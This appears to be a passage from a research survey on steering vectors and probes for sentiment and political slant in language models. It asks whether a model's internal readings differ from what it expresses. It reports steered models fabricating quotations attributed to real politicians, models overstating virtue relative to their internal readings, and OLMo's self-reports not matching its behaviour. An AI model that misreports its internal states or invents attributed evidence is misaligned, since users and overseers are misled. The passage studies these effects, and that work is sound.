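A political position is different from a tone. A conservative essay might praise gun ownership and attack gun control, so steering towards conservatism should make the text more positive about some targets and more negative about others.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a linear representation of political perspective in three models with 7 billion parameters. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers and trained probes on individual attention heads to predict the lawmakers' positions, which came from voting records and ran from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For lawmakers left out of training, predictions from the best head in each model correlated with the true positions at about 0.85, compared with about 0.15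 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorised where famous politicians stand by applying the same probes, without retraining them, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. Predictions that combined the 32 best heads correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80.

Kim and colleagues also read the probes token by token while the models wrote essays about policy. The readings were liberal in a passage about what "those who support immigration" argue and conservative in one about the problems immigration can cause. Such readings may not track the position an essay takes, because the first passage reports what other people think. A balanced essay could produce liberal readings in one paragraph and conservative ones in the next while taking neither side. The researchers present these readings as examples and leave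 systematic testing to future work.

The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. Each essay followed the name of its issue and began with "I believe that". Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding the probes' weights at 16 to 96 attention heads for every generated token. GPT-4o then rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. On a sample of essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating by ten human annotators from across the political spectrum (an intraclass correlation of 0.91).

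| Model | Correlation between steering strength and slant | Share of variance in slant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.607 | 37% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.396 | 16% |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.381 | 15% |

The correlations are for steering at 64 or more heads, and the last column gives their squares. Steering clearly shifts the average slant of the essays, but in Mistral and Vicuna the steering strength poorly predicts the slant of any one essay. Some of the remaining variation comes from the issue. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion and weaker for free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

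Besides changing the position, the vectors made essays on gun control and climate change much longer as the push became more liberal. The added length could reflect a difference in how liberals and conservatives argue, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or a side effect of steering with probe weights, as in the example with *A* and *B*. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, the essays stopped making sense.

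#### Stance reversals

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, meaning it scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

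The difference of means was much worse at predicting party, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be true, but the gap doesn't establish it, because a probe can also outperform the difference of means by cancelling unrelated variation, such as tweet length.

Tam then shifted the model's activation along the probe's direction by 15% to 30% of the activation's length while the model completed 150 prompts on subjects that divide the parties. Given "Medicare for All would", the model described a fairer and more effective system when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Given a prompt about a $15 minimum wage, it wrote of gains for 41 million workers when steered left and a cost of $1,200 per family when steered right.

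In these examples, the opinion about a named target reverses, which is more than a change of tone. But Tam prints only five of the 150 prompts in this comparison, and two of them don't show the intended reversal. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the leftward completion called it a threat to democracy, while the rightward one went on to argue that a larger court would be constitutional. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect, since support for enlarging the court came mainly from Democrats. Tam calls the effects "systematic and predictable" but gives no rate of reversal and no scores from readers or a judge model.

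The steered text also contained invented evidence. The rightward completion about Medicare for All attributed a tax warning with a specific percentage to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could not trace such quotations to anything the politicians had said.

The contents of the direction may help explain this. Tam used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at layer 18 into features. One strongly Republican feature responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement and censorship, and a strongly Democratic one responded to voting rights. The direction therefore seems to combine positions with the subjects each party likes to discuss. Steering along it may first make a certain speaker or subject more likely, which may then lead to the opinion. In the court-packing example, for instance, the threat to democracy appears as a quotation attributed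 to Barack Obama.

### From multiple choice to free text

Raj tested whether steering that works on multiple-choice questions also works when a model writes freely. The study covered seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each steering vector came from pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength, and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard ability tests. These settings were then kept fixed.

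The steering vectors worked well on new multiple-choice questions. They moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 during selection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Raj then gave the models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, with settings chosen to lower scores on the standard tests by no more than 3 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without information about which model had written the response or how Raj had steered that model.

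| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy, the behaviour closest to an expressed opinion, is the only one whose scores rise in the intended order. In one prompt, the user claimed that most recent research on model architectures was on the wrong track. The reply steered towards sycophancy agreed, while the one steered against it was more guarded. Raj picked this example for its contrast, but the average scores differ in the same direction. Steering against sycophancy had about twice the effect of steering towards it.

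Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered. The change of format seems to be the problem. Unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same vectors moved answers in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions on TruthfulQA, a different set of factual questions, when the model had only two options.

This could happen in at least two ways. The vector comes from a position where the model is about to choose between two prepared answers, and it may do little more than shift that choice. Writing free text involves hundreds of smaller choices, with no prepared answers. Alternatively, almost any strong steering may make the model less accurate, and the extra errors could hide the intended effect. Steering did lower accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by an average of 10 percentage points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14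 of 56 conditions.

When a response didn't end, Raj reran it with a higher length limit. If it still didn't end, he removed the whole group of three responses to that prompt. He removed 12 of 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1, seven from steering against refusal and five from steering towards hallucination. These responses were among the most disrupted, so the averages probably understate the damage from steering. Another weakness is that Raj didn't compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

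Steering a model towards answering (B) to "Was the service (A) good or (B) bad?" doesn't guarantee that its next restaurant review will criticise the waiters.

#### When the average hides failures

Steering can be unreliable even on multiple-choice questions. Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of these questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Earlier work had found that steering succeeds on some of these sets and fails on others. Even where the average effect is positive, steering may barely shift individual answers or may shift them in the wrong direction.

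Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences *h*⁺ − *h*⁻ pointed in similar directions across the training pairs. This could matter because the steering vector is then closer in direction to each difference. For example, if there are many pairs and the differences all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.64 with one another, each difference has a cosine of about √0.64 = 0.8 with the steering vector. If the average cosine is only 0.04, that figure falls to 0.2, and the vector captures little of the difference within any one pair.

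Sentiment seems to lie between these cases, since the sentiment deltas in the section on probes typically had a cosine of about 0.5 with their shared direction. If Braun's result also holds for sentiment, a vector averaged over all kinds of events should affect some texts much more than others. A vector built only from restaurant reviews might steer text about restaurants more reliably.

Braun also compared seven types of training prompt. The prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed on the same sets of questions.

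Researchers also have to choose which token positions to take activations from. Raj used the position of the answer, and Tam used the last token of each tweet. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over most of a story, and Choi and Weber averaged over the whole prompt, including its list of possible emotions. Averaging over many tokens may dilute sentiment that a model stores at a few commas or aspect words. The last token may hold a better summary, but it also carries information the model uses to predict the next word. The four experiments used different models and measured different things, so comparing their results doesn't show which position is best.

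### Changing one opinion and leaving the rest alone

A vector that turns a restaurant review hostile might make the model more negative about the food alone or about everything it writes about. To find out which, researchers have to score things that the steering was not supposed to change.

Tam informally tested five prompts that don't mention politics. Pushing the model left and right produced different answers about the American Dream, one drawing on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and the other on a conservative radio programme. The recommended places to live also changed, from Austin and Portland to Oklahoma City and Omaha. Tam describes the answers about cars and home energy as unaffected. But the model recommended a Honda after the leftward push, while its choices after the rightward push included a Tesla and a Prius, so "unaffected" must mean that there was no obvious partisan pattern.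 Tam printed only one answer per setting, so ordinary variation between samples could explain such differences.

Raj checked this more systematically by steering one behaviour while measuring another, for all 42 ordered pairs of behaviours at seven depths in each model. The average side effect on the probability of an answer was largest about 42% of the way through the layers, at about 0.036, and was between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. In three of the four models, most of the layers Raj had selected for steering were at or close to that depth, so side effects peaked roughly where steering worked best.

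The angle between two vectors only weakly predicted these side effects. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to have more positive effects on each other, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. So even if the vectors for food and service were almost at right angles, researchers would still need to measure whether steering one opinion changed the other. Raj's check also used multiple-choice answers, and it compared behaviours rather than targets.

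None of the experiments described here scores two aspects of the same target in the same steered text. Researchers could test this directly by steering a model as it writes restaurant reviews that cover both food and service. One steering vector would come from pairs of reviews that differ only in their verdict on the food, and another from pairs that differ in their verdict on everything. The scores below are invented and use the valence scale from 1 to 9.

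| Condition | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|
| unsteered | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| food vector subtracted | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| general vector subtracted | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Someone who scored only the text's opinion of the food would think the general vector had worked. The food vector lowers the food score by 3.5 points and the service score by only 0.5, which would be good evidence of control over one opinion. The small drop for service might come from the vector itself or from the harsh words already written about the food. Finding out which would require steering the model with the text held fixed.

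### What the model does without the vector

Choi and Weber conclude that the directions they found are "actively involved" in how the model generates emotion, but steering alone can't establish this. Braun's seven types of prompt are a reason for caution, because if several different vectors can steer the same behaviour, the success of one doesn't show that it is the representation the model normally uses.

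The part of a model that best predicts a property may be a poor place to steer it. In Vicuna, the best attention head for predicting a lawmaker's position was in layer 24 of 32. But when Kim and colleagues compared steering in different regions of the models, steering in the middle-to-last layers had almost no effect on the text.

Tam also tried ablation, deleting the partisan component at layer 18 during generation. A prompt about Bernie Sanders then produced a plain biographical description, as expected if the direction had caused the slant. But the completion about Medicare for All was still conservative, calling the policy a step back for patient care, and the one about repealing Obamacare was still liberal. Tam doesn't include unsteered completions for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the deletion changed. She suggests that the remaining slant may be spread across the model's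 weights or lie along other directions, or that later layers may rebuild it.

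## Comparing the internal reading with the expressed one

Steering usually changes a model's activations and its text together, so it can't show whether the sentiment in the two ever differs. Researchers can find a gap only by measuring both for the same prompt, or by holding the text fixed and changing only the activations. Three recent studies, on imaginary places, a whistleblower's motives and party politics, come close to doing this, but none compares a probe's reading with a score of the opinion in free text.

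### Two meaningless zones

In Berg and Kaiser's experiments, a model "visits" two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. For each zone, the model gets six prompts that name the zone and ask for a few sentences about its present experience there. The researchers steer the model by adding a valence vector to its activations during the turns about one zone (S), but not the other (U). Then they turn the steering off and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in.

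The vector is the difference between the mean activations on short first-person passages about positive states, such as relief, and on those about negative states, such as dread. Berg and Kaiser removed from it the ten main directions in which activations on neutral passages varied, then added the result at each model's middle layer. At full strength, the added vector was 15% to 70% of the typical activation length, depending on how strongly each model could be steered before its text became incoherent.

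The outcome is the *choice margin*,

log *p*(S) − log *p*(U)

where *p*(S) and *p*(U) are the probabilities of the two zone names. For one-token names this is the logit difference from earlier sections.

A positive margin after positive steering proves little by itself, because the words the model wrote while steered could explain it. With negative steering, for example, OLMo-2-32B described one zone as full of heavy silence and flickering lights, and that description alone could lead it to choose against the zone. Berg and Kaiser therefore calculated the margin twice, first with the KV cache left over from the steered run and then with a cache rebuilt from the same words without steering. The second margin gives the *text channel*, the effect of the words. The difference between the two margins gives the *hidden-state channel*, the effect of whatever else the steered cache contains.

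The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Cache | *p*(S) | *p*(U) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| left over from the steered run | 0.75 | 0.15 | log 5 = 1.61 |
| rebuilt from the same words without steering | 0.60 | 0.36 | log 1.67 = 0.51 |

The text channel is 0.51 and the hidden-state channel is 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. The words alone make S 1.67 times as likely as U, and the hidden state triples that ratio. In a single session, the 0.51 would also include any preference for the name "K7" or for a description that happened to turn out well. Berg and Kaiser assigned the zones at random and averaged over many sessions, which cancels these effects.

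A weakness of this design is that the model wrote the descriptions under steering, so the hidden state might matter only when it matches gloomy or cheerful words. In a second design, the model writes all twelve descriptions without steering, and the researchers steer only while the program builds the cache for the turns about S, so the visible text is identical at every dose.

One session from this second design illustrates the effect's size, though it is not an average. OLMo described Zone W6 as a cosy room and Zone H0 as a sterile one. Its margin in favour of W6 was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering, so the odds rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. OLMo chose W6 both times, so someone who read only the transcript would not have noticed the change. Across 160 sessions, OLMo's margin rose steadily with the dose. The two designs gave similar estimates. In matched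 runs, the estimates differed detectably in three of the seven models, by 11% to 16%.

### What the zone controls rule out

Any large disturbance might affect a choice, so Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment with 24 random directions of the same length. In OLMo these had much smaller effects, centred near zero. But a random direction is a weak control because it probably doesn't correspond to any concept in the model, so they also tried directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these had smaller effects than valence. Some of them shifted the margin against the zone whether their sign was positive or negative, as if any interference would do so.

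Asking which zone to *avoid* reversed the effect. This is strong evidence that steering doesn't just make a zone's name more prominent, because a prominent name should come up more often under either question. Most models could still repeat the descriptions word for word after steering, so it hadn't simply scrambled their record of the zone, though recall did get worse in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B at high doses. The effect persisted even when the researchers replaced the descriptions with empty replies.

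Two of the seven models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect in the main test. When Berg and Kaiser combined the "continue" and "avoid" questions, valence had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven. But in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the "avoid" question, and in Gemma the effect shrank at the largest doses. Five out of seven is therefore the fairer summary, and only four models showed the effect when they wrote under steering.

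The effect passed mostly through the cached keys in Llama-3.1-8B, mostly through the cached values in Qwen3-14B, and through both in OLMo.

### A mood or a verdict on the place

Berg and Kaiser tested the first section's distinction between a feeling and an evaluation of a target by rewriting the visits so that someone called Maya made them. They steered the passages about Maya's visits and then asked the model for its own choice. In OLMo, this had 1.08 times the effect of steering the model's own visits. The ratio was 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama. Other wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, and steering the model's own visits did not have a consistently larger effect in any model.

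They then put the model's visits and Maya's in the same conversation and asked the model to predict which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering moved these predictions at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. Since Sam had no experience of the zones, the valence seems to have become a property of the place, like a restaurant's reputation. That makes it more like an opinion of a target than a mood.

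This is a very limited example of an opinion, though. The zones have only the qualities the model makes up, so there is little evidence to counteract the hidden valence. Changing the model's opinion of a restaurant with forty bad reviews would be harder. The output is again a single name, and the researchers put the valence into the cache themselves.

### When the link appears in training

OLMo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could run the same transcripts and the same steering vector through each. Both channels were small in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. They grew after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example dialogues. They reached roughly their final size after direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

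Valence vectors computed separately at each training stage were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995, so preference training seems to have taught the model to use a representation it already had. However, the influence of the text grew along with that of the hidden valence. The base model may not treat the last prompt as a request to choose, in which case its weak response is little evidence about hidden valence in particular.

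In a further test, OLMo's statements about itself didn't match its behaviour. The researchers gave it a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random steering. In one transcript, it used the tool in the same turn that it denied having personal experiences. The steered replies stayed in the conversation, so this test can't show whether OLMo was responding to the steering itself or to the text of its earlier replies.

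### Virtue and malice on one scale

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared internal and expressed readings without altering the model. Their prompt describes a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for services nobody provided. He reports the colleague in some versions and keeps quiet in others. The model then rates its agreement with a statement about his motive, for example that he wanted to help others, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

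Both readings come from one forward pass, meaning a single run of Gemma 4 12B over the prompt. The expressed rating is the average of the six digits, weighted by their probabilities:

*R* = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1 to 6

after rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The internal reading comes from a probe applied to the activations at the same position. Wu and Shi trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each told in four versions that differ only in the sentence explaining why the person acted.

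A probe's output and a six-point rating have different units, so the researchers used the training texts to put them on a common scale:

index = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the motive − average for the opposite motive)

The table gives the results for the case in which Dr Bauer reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office. Duty is paired with its opposite, intent to harm, and concern for others with self-interest. Texts that state the motive average 1, and texts that state its opposite average 0.

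| Motive | Internal | Expressed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |

The results for a report to the authorities were similar. Wu and Shi had registered their hypotheses and decision rule before this run. They conclude that the model expresses more virtue in its answers than it represents internally, whereas it gives low ratings for malice because it represents little malice.

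The result in the last row is less certain than they suggest. The estimate, −0.12, is at the lower limit of its interval. The interval comes from refitting the probe on resampled events, so nearly all the refits must have given a higher value than the original fit. Another standard method corrects for such a shift by reflecting the interval around the estimate. With the rounded figures, that gives about −0.30 to −0.12, which excludes zero and would count as suppression of malice. The same happens for reports to the authorities. Any suppression would still be small, since adding one sentence that gave Dr Bauer a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

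The grudge sentence shows that the probe responds to malice that the text only implies. In the equivalent check for self-interest, a sentence about a rivalry for a job raised the rating by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. A low self-interest reading is therefore weak evidence that the model represents little self-interest.

The large gap for duty may not reflect a difference between what the model represents and what it reports. One of the statements is that Dr Bauer wanted to do the right thing. A model could agree because reporting fraud is the right thing to do, whatever it infers about his motive. This could explain why the rating went above 1, the average for texts that state duty outright. A probe trained on sentences about motives might not detect this approval of the act.

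It is also unclear whether the rating depends on what the probe reads. In an earlier experiment on intent to harm, Wu and Shi shifted the activations along the probe's weights by up to five times the distance between the two sets of training texts, but the rating moved by at most 0.07 on the common scale. Shifting the activations along the difference of means did change the rating.

Finally, the model gave its expressed reading as a digit and wrote no text. In a separate test, it completed a sentence about why an employee in a similar scenario had acted as he did. It named malice in 0% to 1% of completions, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of human answers. This agrees with the low ratings for malice. When the scenario included a grudge, the model named malice in 55% to 93% of completions.

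For duty, the model's ratings and text match less closely. When the employee reported the problem internally or to the regulator, the model named duty in 35% of completions, while people named it in 72% to 74% of answers. Yet the model's ratings of duty were about level with human ratings for internal reports and 0.60 points higher for reports to the authorities. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results suggest that higher ratings than people give don't necessarily mean more mentions in the text. Wu and Shi took no probe readings during the completions.

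### Balanced text and a partisan direction

A direction can also persist in a model whose text shows no sign of it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) took the partisan direction from her steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared that model with its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions or on human preferences. She ran 84 unfinished sentences through both models and projected their layer 18 activations onto the direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

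| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The base model wrote partisan text, calling abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The Instruct model listed arguments on both sides or described the policy. Tam concludes that post-training left the internal partisan structure intact but disconnected it from the text.

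On these prompts, the internal readings and the text changed together, with the readings moving into a narrow band as the text became balanced. The Instruct model can still separate Democratic from Republican tweets, but that is different from holding a partisan view of Medicare that its text conceals. Tam fitted the direction only to the Instruct model, and she warns that the base model's scores shouldn't count as measurements of partisanship without a probe trained on the base model.

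Tam's causal evidence comes from steering single features found by a sparse autoencoder. Adding a feature for attacks on Joe Biden made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described their purpose. Tam notes that the partisan score moved equally in both models, but this was inevitable, because adding the same vector always changes the projection by the same amount. In her earlier experiment, steering along the whole direction did reverse some of the Instruct model's stances, so post-training may weaken the connection between the internal reading and the expressed one, but it does not remove it.

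A false gap between the internal reading and the text can easily appear. The Instruct model's average of 0.169, for example, could be mistaken for a hidden Republican lean beneath balanced text. Tam found that 68% of the score was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most responds to numbered lists and formal citations, which are more common in the Republican tweets in her dataset, so the model scored as slightly Republican partly because it writes in lists.

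### A suppressed opinion or knowledge of partisans

There are two ways to read the surviving direction. The Instruct model may have political opinions that post-training stops it from expressing. Or it may have no such opinions but still represent how Democrats and Republicans write, which it needs in order to summarise either side. The two readings make different predictions:

| Test | Suppressed opinion | Knowledge of how partisans write |
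|---|---|---|
| Ask about one policy in many neutral wordings and formats | the reading leans the same way each time | the lean changes with the wording or disappears |
| Quote the policy's critics, then its supporters | a stable lean remains beneath the quotations | the reading follows whoever is speaking |
| Force a choice on each policy | earlier readings predict the choice, even among similar topics | they predict little beyond the topic |
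| Patch in activations from the base model | the same side emerges from differently slanted prompts | the side depends on the prompt |

The evidence so far fits the second reading better. Tam identified five features with recognisable political content, and none of them was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts. The model could store an opinion elsewhere, but these features provide no evidence of one. The base model's printed completions also lean left on some issues and right on others, as expected from a program that imitates many writers.

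The patching test has a precedent in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compared six base models with their post-trained versions at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock then swapped activations between training stages in two models. From the middle layers onwards, swapping them at positions after the text, such as those of the question, transferred the change in answers, but swapping them at the text's own positions did not. Post-training had mostly changed how the models used the information when answering.

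Researchers can check both the probe and the model against the correct answer when the question is who wrote a text, but a model's opinion of Medicare for All has no correct answer to check against. The nearest substitute is a lean that stays the same across many wordings of the question, and Tam's 84 prompts weren't designed to test for one.

### Does the probe add anything?

Many claims about hidden knowledge start from a probe that predicts whether a model's written answer is correct. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli question these claims in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They compared such probes with ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. On new material, the visible features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856.

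That difference is tiny, and the labels in this test came from crude keyword matching. With labels from two judge models and a 4-billion-parameter writer, the visible features had a larger lead, scoring 0.947 to 0.818 under the strict definition of correctness. The models often failed by writing fragments, so anyone reading the answer could see it was wrong. These tests concerned correctness rather than sentiment, but the objection seems to apply at least as strongly to sentiment, because a reader can tell the verdict of a review full of words like "bland" and "rude" without any access to activations.

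A gap can also shrink when researchers look at the model's probabilities instead of its chosen word. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The logit difference between "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887, so the knowledge was less concealed than the probe result alone suggests. The difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for every conclusion, which is why the model always answered "YES". Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

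They use this comparison to distinguish three cases:

- *Miscalibrated*: the output probabilities rank the items well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place.
- *Concealed*: a probe ranks them well, but the output probabilities don't.
- *Absent*: neither does.

Suppose a chatbot calls every restaurant "great" but gives "terrible" a higher probability for the bad ones. Its evaluation is miscalibrated, and we can detect this from the output probabilities without a probe. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for confidence, where probes gave better-calibrated estimates than the probabilities written in the model's text.

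A misplaced cut-off affects which answer the model gives, but it can't make the evidence for "AI" stronger for human texts than for AI texts. Laubrock often found that reversed order, so the models that showed it must have been misusing the information or relying on the wrong information.

### Controls for a claimed gap

Someone who claims that a model's internal evaluation of a restaurant differs from the evaluation in its review needs to rule out several more mundane explanations.

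| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Take both readings for the same target and aspect, in the same response | the probe tracks the food and the judge scores the service |
| Train a predictor on the visible text alone and test it on new topics | the probe recovers wording, topic or format |
| Check the probabilities of alternative answers | the cut-off is misplaced and nothing is hidden |
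| Remove the evidence from the prompt and run the probe again | the probe relies on the plausibility of the statement |
| State the evaluation outright, then only imply it | the probe or the judge misses evaluations of this kind |
| Steer with random and unrelated directions of the same length | any disturbance has the same effect |
| Repeat both measurements with new wordings and a second judge | the gap is measurement error |

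In the logic task, the fourth control removed the premises, so the model had nothing to check a conclusion against. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises in place, so much of the apparent checking was sensitivity to how the conclusion sounded. A probe for opinions of restaurants could similarly pick up that "the waiters ignored us" sounds negative, regardless of what the model has read about the restaurant.

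Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text design avoids several of these problems, because identical words can't explain a difference in the outcome. Researchers could extend it to free text by building two caches over the same neutral description of a restaurant, one with steering and one without, and having the model write a review from each. Judges who didn't know which cache produced which review could then score each review's opinions of the food and the service separately.

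## Locating the source of an opinion in a long response

Berg and Kaiser's experiments show that hidden valence can affect a model's later choices, but not which layers or attention heads supply that valence in ordinary use. Researchers call the search for the responsible parts *localisation*. Suppose a chatbot writes a 150-word review that praises a restaurant's food and criticises its service. Successful localisation would find parts of the model that researchers could alter to change the verdict on the service without changing the verdict on the food.

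Patching can do something like this for the last word of "Overall, the restaurant was". A 150-word review is much harder.

### What makes long text harder

The complaint "we waited an hour and nobody apologised" has no single answer token at which to measure a logit difference. Measuring only at "apologised" would miss anything about the opinion that was already determined by the time the model wrote "waited".

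An intervention can also have different effects on different wordings of the same complaint. In this invented example, complaints become more common while the first wording becomes rarer:

| Wording of the complaint | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "we waited an hour" | 10% | 6% |
| "the staff ignored us" | 5% | 12% |
| "the service was slow" | 5% | 12% |
| any of the three | 20% | 30% |

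Someone who tracked only the first sentence would conclude that the intervention had made the model less critical.

Early words also affect later ones, so a review that starts with "Unfortunately" instead of "Lovely" will probably stay more negative even if the intervention stops after that word. Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text design avoids this problem, but because the review's opinion is also fixed, the design works only for what the model writes or chooses afterwards.

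When a text covers several aspects, each needs a separate score. Writing more about one aspect can also leave less room for the others, so an intervention that makes the model write more about the food in a restaurant review may cause it to leave out the service entirely.

A person or judge model has to read the model's finished review before scoring it. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues point out in *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* that such judgements are costly and give only coarse feedback about an intervention. A judge that scores in whole points on a nine-point scale will rarely change its score because one sentence is slightly warmer.

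Finally, an intervention can change the score by damaging the text. Suppose the average score for the food is 7, and removing a head turns 10% of the reviews into gibberish, which the judge scores as a neutral 5. The average falls by 0.2, although no readable review has become more critical. Discarding the gibberish helps only if the discarded reviews would otherwise have expressed the same opinions as the rest.

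### The quantity to measure

Let *y* be a response to prompt *x*, and let *s*ₐ(*y*) be the score that a judge gives to the opinion of aspect *a* in that response. The effect of an intervention on component *c* is the change in the expected score:

Δₐ(*c*) = E[*s*ₐ(*y*) with the intervention on *c*] − E[*s*ₐ(*y*) without it]

Writing out the two expectations gives

Δₐ(*c*) = Σ [*p*_c(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*)] × *s*ₐ(*y*), summed over all possible responses *y*

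where *p*_c is the probability of a response under the intervention. This definition handles the different wordings correctly, because every complaint about the service counts, however the model phrases it. It also includes the effect of early words on later ones, since *p*_c(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole response.

A single run of the model gives a logit difference exactly, but the sum above has too many terms for any computer to list, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample of responses.

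The score *s*ₐ(*y*) is undefined when a review never mentions the aspect. Researchers can average over the reviews that do mention it, but they should also report what fraction do. Otherwise, an intervention that stops the model from mentioning bad service will look as though it improved the model's opinion of the service.

### What a direct search would cost

A standard formula gives the number of responses per condition needed to detect a shift of δ when scores have a standard deviation of σ:

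*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. For illustration, take a shift of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8:

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.01 ≈ 1,000

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads. Testing each one on a single type of prompt would take about a million responses, and a judge would have to read them all.

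Even a million responses are too few for a reliable search. With 1,024 tests at 5% significance, about 51 heads would pass by chance if no head had any effect. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests corrects for this, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.06 and the number of responses needed to about 3.1 million.

Larger shifts take far fewer responses to detect, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. Detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 40 responses per condition at the original significance level, or about 41,000 for all the heads. Researchers could also intervene on whole layers first, which would take 32,000 responses for a shift of 0.1, and then test single heads only in the layers that show an effect. Testing only for large shifts or starting with whole layers can miss an opinion that depends on several heads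 in different layers.

### Scoring fixed responses instead

In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measure how an intervention changes the probabilities of two responses that the model has already written. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), therefore needs no sampling during the search.

The method starts with a pair of prompts that differ in one word. In the task that most resembles giving an opinion, the user shows the model a haiku and asks for a critique. The original prompt *p* says "I love this haiku" and the contrasting prompt *p*′ says "I hate this haiku". The model answers the first with praise (response *r*) and the second with criticism (response *r*′).

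The researchers then run the model on the original prompt, but replace one head's output *z* with *z*′, the output of the same head on the contrasting prompt. The head's score is

IE = log π(*r*′ | *p*, *z* ← *z*′) − log π(*r* | *p*, *z* ← *z*′)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a whole response and IE stands for indirect effect. A high score means that the critical response has become more likely relative to the favourable one, even though the user still says "love". The formula doesn't subtract the same difference without the patch. That difference is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking.

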